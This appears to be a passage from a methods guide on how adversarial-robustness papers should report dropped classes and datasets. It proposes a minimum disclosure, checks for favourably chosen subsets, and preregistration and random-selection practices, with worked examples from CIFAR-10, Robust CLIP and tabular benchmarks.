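Current standards for machine-learning papers call for a lot of detail about attacks and models, but hardly any about which classes or datasets the researchers left out. Reporting a few more numbers would supply most of the missing information.

### What existing standards ask for

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is specific to defences against adversarial examples. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, requires a more general checklist with every paper and rejects papers that lack it. Neither checklist mentions dropped classes, images or datasets. The table shows the closest clauses in each.

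| Checklist | Closest clause | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, attack settings | Report all settings "and the way in which they were determined" | A list of classes isn't an attack setting |
| NeurIPS, limitations | Discuss the scope of the claims if the method was "only tested on a few datasets or with a few runs" | It doesn't cover tests on part of a dataset |
| NeurIPS, experimental details | Specify data splits, settings and "how they were chosen" | The question is about training details |
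| NeurIPS, computing resources | Disclose whether the project used more compute than the reported experiments | The results of the unreported experiments |

The last clause would require a researcher who attacked ten classes and reported six to disclose the extra compute, but not her results on the other four.

The NeurIPS checklist question about claims is more useful to reviewers. NeurIPS asks that a paper's claims reflect how far its results are likely to generalise. It warns that reviewers will view a "no" to this question unfavourably, although it accepts a properly justified "no" to most others. A paper that tests six CIFAR-10 classes and claims robustness "on CIFAR-10" fails this requirement even if it states its selection rule. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on their checklist, because a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item.

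From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted access to the time-series archive of Dau and colleagues had to promise informally to test on all of its datasets. Some used only part of the archive anyway, and Dau and colleagues suspect that some of them avoided citing it so that nobody would notice. A requirement to include a table of full results is easier to enforce than a promise, because reviewers can check that the table is there.

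### A minimum report

The items below would let readers judge a selection and compare the result with other papers.

| What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| The classes, datasets and image identifiers kept | Comparing results from different images, when two random draws of 1,000 can easily differ by a few points |
| The selection rule, with a dated record of when the researchers fixed it | Mistaking a rule written after the attack for one written before it |
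| The model whose accuracy the rule used | Giving a defence an easier test because it lowers clean accuracy on hard classes |
| Whether the label space changed, and whether the researchers then reran the attack | Mistaking the effect of masked or merged answers for robustness |
| C and R on the full benchmark and on the subset | Taking the subset's score for the benchmark's |
| Results for every class, as counts | Overlooking a weak class, or trusting a percentage that comes from five images |
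| The denominator of the attack success rate | Treating two different fractions as the same measure |
| The other subsets tried, with their results | Mistaking the best of several results for a typical one |

A study need only report three counts for each class: the images tested, those the model classified correctly before the attack, and those it classified correctly both before and under attack. For a benchmark with 47 classes, that would be 141 numbers. Readers can add up the counts for any set of classes and calculate its C, R, accuracy drop and attack success rate, as long as the model and its label space stay the same.

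If researchers publish a file with one line per image, giving the image's identifier, its true class and the model's answers before and under attack, readers can merge similar classes and count the errors that remain. They can also compare two models image by image, which is more precise than comparing two averages.

Such a file also helps when a study uses several attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an image as a success if any attack fools the model on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on 30 of 100 initially correct images and another on 25, with 15 images in common. Together they succeed on 40, but a table with a separate row for each attack would show at most 30. Carlini and colleagues note that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined figure.

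A paper that uses "the full benchmark" also needs to state which version, as NeurIPS already asks for existing datasets. The archive of Dau and colleagues grew from 85 to 128 datasets in 2018, so "all the datasets" could mean either number.

### Three checks on a chosen subset

Researchers can run three checks on their own selection. Readers can also run the first two if the paper includes results for every class or dataset.

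#### Plot the result against the clean-accuracy threshold

This check shows whether a conclusion depends on the exact cut-off.

1. Calculate the clean accuracy for each class or dataset, using the model named in the selection rule.
2. Calculate the reported result with no minimum accuracy.
3. Raise the minimum until the weakest class or dataset drops out, and calculate the result again.
4. Repeat until only a few remain, then plot the results and mark the threshold that the study used.

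The researcher runs the attack only once, because each point on the plot uses the same altered images. The table shows the check applied to the 13 datasets in *Robust CLIP*, with the original CLIP's clean accuracy as the threshold. The last column is FARE-4's average robust accuracy minus TeCoA-4's, calculated from the published figures.

| Minimum clean accuracy | Datasets kept | FARE-4's lead |
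|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0.5 points |
| 55% | 11 | 0.0 points |
| 59% | 10 | −0.1 points |
| 62% | 9 | 0.3 points |
| 70% | 8 | −0.2 points |
| 75% | 7 | −0.1 points |
| 79% | 6 | −0.8 points |
| 80% | 5 | −1.0 points |

The ranking of TeCoA-4 and FARE-4 reverses three times as the threshold rises. TeCoA-4 would appear more robust at a threshold of 59% and FARE-4 at 62%, although sampling error could explain either difference.

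If the line on the plot is nearly flat, the choice of threshold hardly matters. If it rises steadily, the score depends on how many hard classes the study kept, so the paper should give the result at several thresholds. If the chosen threshold is at an isolated peak, the paper should explain the choice.

#### Compare the subset with others of the same size

This check shows how typical the chosen subset is.

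1. List every subset with the same number of classes or datasets. If there are too many, draw 10,000 at random.
2. Calculate the result for each one from the results per class or dataset.
3. Report the share of subsets whose result is at least as favourable as that of the chosen one.

There are about 1.5 trillion ways to choose 16 classes out of 47, so nobody could test them all. With 10,000 random draws, the margin of error on the share is at most 1 percentage point.

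For CIFAR-10, the check would show that the subset with 63.7% robust accuracy scores highest of all 210 six-class subsets. Similarly, on the five datasets in *Robust CLIP* where the original CLIP has at least 80% clean accuracy, FARE-4 averages 52.9% robust accuracy, the fourth-highest average among the 1,287 possible sets of five.

A high rank shows that 52.9% is a poor estimate of FARE-4's robustness on the whole collection. It doesn't prove cherry-picking, because the 80% rule doesn't use attack results. Unlike the inspector's test, this check needs no new experiments. But it doesn't work if the researchers retrained the model on the kept classes, because each subset would then need its own model.

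#### Choose with one model and measure on another

This check shows how much a model gains from a selection based on its own mistakes.

1. Pick a reference model that isn't part of the comparison, and name it before running any attack.
2. Run it on the unaltered images and apply the selection rule to its results.
3. Attack the models under test on the resulting list of classes or datasets.
4. Apply the same rule to each tested model's own clean accuracy, and report that score next to the first.

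If the original CLIP is the reference model and the minimum clean accuracy is 70%, eight of the 13 datasets qualify, and FARE-4's robust accuracy on them averages 38.7%. FARE-4's own clean accuracy reaches 70% on only five of these eight, where its robust accuracy averages 52.9%. Selecting datasets by FARE-4's clean accuracy instead of CLIP's would therefore raise FARE-4's average robust accuracy by 14 points.

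Selecting classes with a reference model doesn't completely remove luck, because different networks tend to fail on the same images. If a class has unusually easy test images, both the reference model and the tested model will probably do well on it. Researchers can reduce this problem by selecting classes on one half of the images and running the attack on the other half.

### A model disclosure

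Suppose a study keeps 16 of the 47 classes in a road-sign dataset. Its disclosure could read as follows, with invented figures:

> We trained a classifier on all 47 sign types and report results for 16 of them. We kept each type that had at least 30 test images and on which a separate reference network, which we did not attack, had a clean accuracy of at least 80%. This removed 27 types with too few images and 4 with low accuracy. We published the rule and the list of types on 3 March and ran the first attack on 10 March. The classifier could still answer with any of the 47 types. On all 2,000 test images, it was right on 1,650 before the attack (C = 82.5%) and on 750 both before and under attack (R = 37.5%). On the 1,500 images of the 16 types, it was right on 1,380 (C = 92%) and 690 (R = 46%). The attack fooled it on 54.5% of the initially correct images across all types, and on 50% for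 the 16. After seeing the results, we also tried a minimum clean accuracy of 70%, which keeps 18 types and gives R = 44.4%. Of 10,000 random sets of 16 types, 4% had an R of at least 46%. The supplement lists the image identifiers, the counts for each type and the classifier's answer for each image.

Readers can also subtract these figures to get the result for the 31 dropped types. Those types have 500 images. The classifier got 270 of them right before the attack and 60 of those right under attack, so the attack success rate is 210/270, or 78%. The attack therefore works much better on the signs that the study left out, and results on the 16 types alone make the classifier look more robust than it is on the whole dataset.

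### Choosing without seeing the results

#### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before running the experiment. For an attack study, the plan would name the benchmark, the selection rule, the reference model and the main measure. Researchers can still check that their baseline works by running the model on unaltered images. They can then apply the rule and publish the list of classes before starting the attack. The plan can also cover problems they expect, for example by stating that they will separately report classes with clean accuracy below 60%.

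A preregistration date proves only that the researchers made their choice before they had their own results. They could still preregister a rule that earlier papers show to be favourable, such as dropping cats from CIFAR-10, so the plan also needs to give a reason for the rule that doesn't depend on the expected score.

#### Random subsets

A random draw of classes doesn't favour any claim, but it can be unlucky. Researchers can reduce this risk by drawing separately from strong and weak classes, which they can identify from published results for another defence, without any results of their own. On CIFAR-10, for example, airplane, automobile, horse, ship and truck are in the stronger half for TRADES under PGD. Drawing three classes from each half reduces the standard deviation of robust accuracy across draws from 4.1 points to 2.3 for Tian and colleagues' standard network.

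Publishing the random seed, the number that determines the draw, lets others reproduce it. *ChartAct* (2026), a benchmark for understanding dynamic charts, fully describes how it chose its two 300-case subsets and gives their seeds, 20260521 and 20261521. Each subset starts empty. At each step, the procedure finds the eight cases that would make the subset most similar to the full benchmark and adds one at random, with weights that give the best candidate a 37% chance. Once the subset has 300 cases, a final search swaps cases in and out.

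A published seed doesn't show how many others the researchers tried. Using a seed that they can't choose freely, such as the date of their preregistration, leaves them less room to search for a favorable one.

#### Subsets that preserve rankings

Researchers who compare many models on many datasets may want a small subset on which the models rank in the same order as on the full collection. In *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, Gusev and Zaytsev (2026) tested several ways to choose one without using the compared models' results. They described each dataset by properties such as its size and class balance. The farthest-first method starts with the dataset least like the average, then repeatedly adds the one whose distance to the nearest dataset already chosen is largest.

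They compared the methods with random choice for subsets of 2 to 20 datasets, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last two columns below are averages over these subset sizes, calculated from the published totals.

| Collection | Datasets | Models | Random choice | Farthest-first (cosine distance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series classification | 112 | 35 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
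| Language tasks | 57 | 31 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recommender systems | 30 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Random subsets already preserve most of the order in the first two collections, and farthest-first adds only about 0.03. The true gain may be smaller, because Gusev and Zaytsev show each method with the dataset description that worked best, chosen from up to six for time series. On synthetic data, farthest-first gained almost nothing when the descriptions were unrelated to model performance.

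A subset can roughly preserve the overall order of the models without ranking the best one first. Gusev and Zaytsev report the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores that are normally 1 if the subset ranks the best model first, 1/2 if it ranks that model second, and so on. On language tasks, the mean was 0.64 for random subsets and 0.44 for farthest-first subsets. Random subsets would therefore be better for showing that a defence ranks first on these tasks.

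A typical method needed about five time-series datasets, or 15 recommender datasets, to reach an average correlation of 0.90. For the lower end of the confidence interval to reach 0.90, about 11 time-series datasets were needed, and no method reached it for recommender systems with up to 20 datasets.

These subsets are designed to preserve models' rankings, not their scores. Farthest-first picks unusual datasets, so a model's average accuracy on them may be far from its average on the full collection. An attack study could use such a subset to compare defences, but not to estimate robust accuracy on the whole benchmark. Gusev and Zaytsev didn't test rankings under attack, so researchers would need to check that the method preserves those too.

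#### When "random" means the best of 10,000

A study of tabular data appears to give stronger evidence for random choice. In *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Methods on Tabular Datasets*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried to choose 45 of 300 datasets that would preserve the average ranks of 13 methods. They chose the datasets using some of the methods' results, then checked the ranks of the other methods. The table shows the average error in rank positions.

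| Selection | Error for methods used in the selection | Error for other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy: repeatedly add the dataset that reduces the error most | 1.07 | 1.60 |
| Clustering: pick one dataset from each group with similar results | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| "Random" | 0.16 | 0.36 |

But "random" here means that Ye and colleagues drew 10,000 random subsets and kept the one whose ranks were closest to the full benchmark's. This selection isn't outcome-blind, and it gives little evidence of how well a single random draw would do. It does show that trying many complete subsets can work better than building one greedily. A greedy search can get stuck because it never reconsiders its early choices. *ChartAct* tries to avoid this with random picks and swaps.

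The error more than doubles for methods that were not used in the selection. A subset chosen to match the known results of existing defences may likewise be less accurate for a new defence.

### Cost, space and uninformative benchmarks

Some attacks are too slow to run on a full benchmark, which is a good reason to report robust accuracy on only part of it. NeurIPS similarly accepts heavy computation as a justification for omitting error bars. But a slow attack doesn't justify leaving out clean accuracy, which needs only one run of the model per image and no gradients, while a 20-step PGD attack needs 20 gradient computations per image.

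Researchers can also attack a random sample of the dropped images. In the invented road-sign study, the attack succeeded on 78% of the images in the dropped classes that the model had initially classified correctly. A random sample of 100 such images would estimate this rate with a margin of error of about 8 points, enough to show that the rate is well above the 50% for the kept classes.

Lack of space is a weaker excuse for omitting results. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages but sets no limit for appendices, and Dau and colleagues point out that researchers can put detailed spreadsheets online. NeurIPS does object to moving experiments that are critical to the main claims into an appendix, so the results for the full benchmark and the subset belong in the main text, where they take up two rows of a table. The counts for each class can go in the appendix.

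A more serious objection is that the full result may be uninformative, for example because some classes have only one test image or the model does no better than chance on a dataset. Researchers can still include these cases in the full result and explain why they draw no separate conclusions from them. Publishing the counts lets readers see the problem.

A model retrained on only the kept classes can't give the correct answer for the dropped ones. Researchers who retrain this way could train a second classifier on all 47 classes and attack both. If that takes too much time or compute, they can describe their test as a new 16-class task and avoid comparing its scores with results on all 47.

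Sometimes an unrepresentative subset is more useful than the full benchmark. Ye and colleagues also built a second set of 45 datasets, some favouring neural networks, some favouring tree-based methods and some favouring neither. They used it to compare three ways of feeding numbers into a simple neural network. One of the alternatives improved the network's average rank among the three versions from 2.53 to 1.62 (1 is best) on datasets that favour tree-based methods, but worsened it from 1.17 to 2.24 on datasets that favour neural networks. An average over all datasets would have partly hidden these opposite effects. They explain how they picked the datasets and report the groups separately, so readers have no reason to take either result as typical of tabular data.
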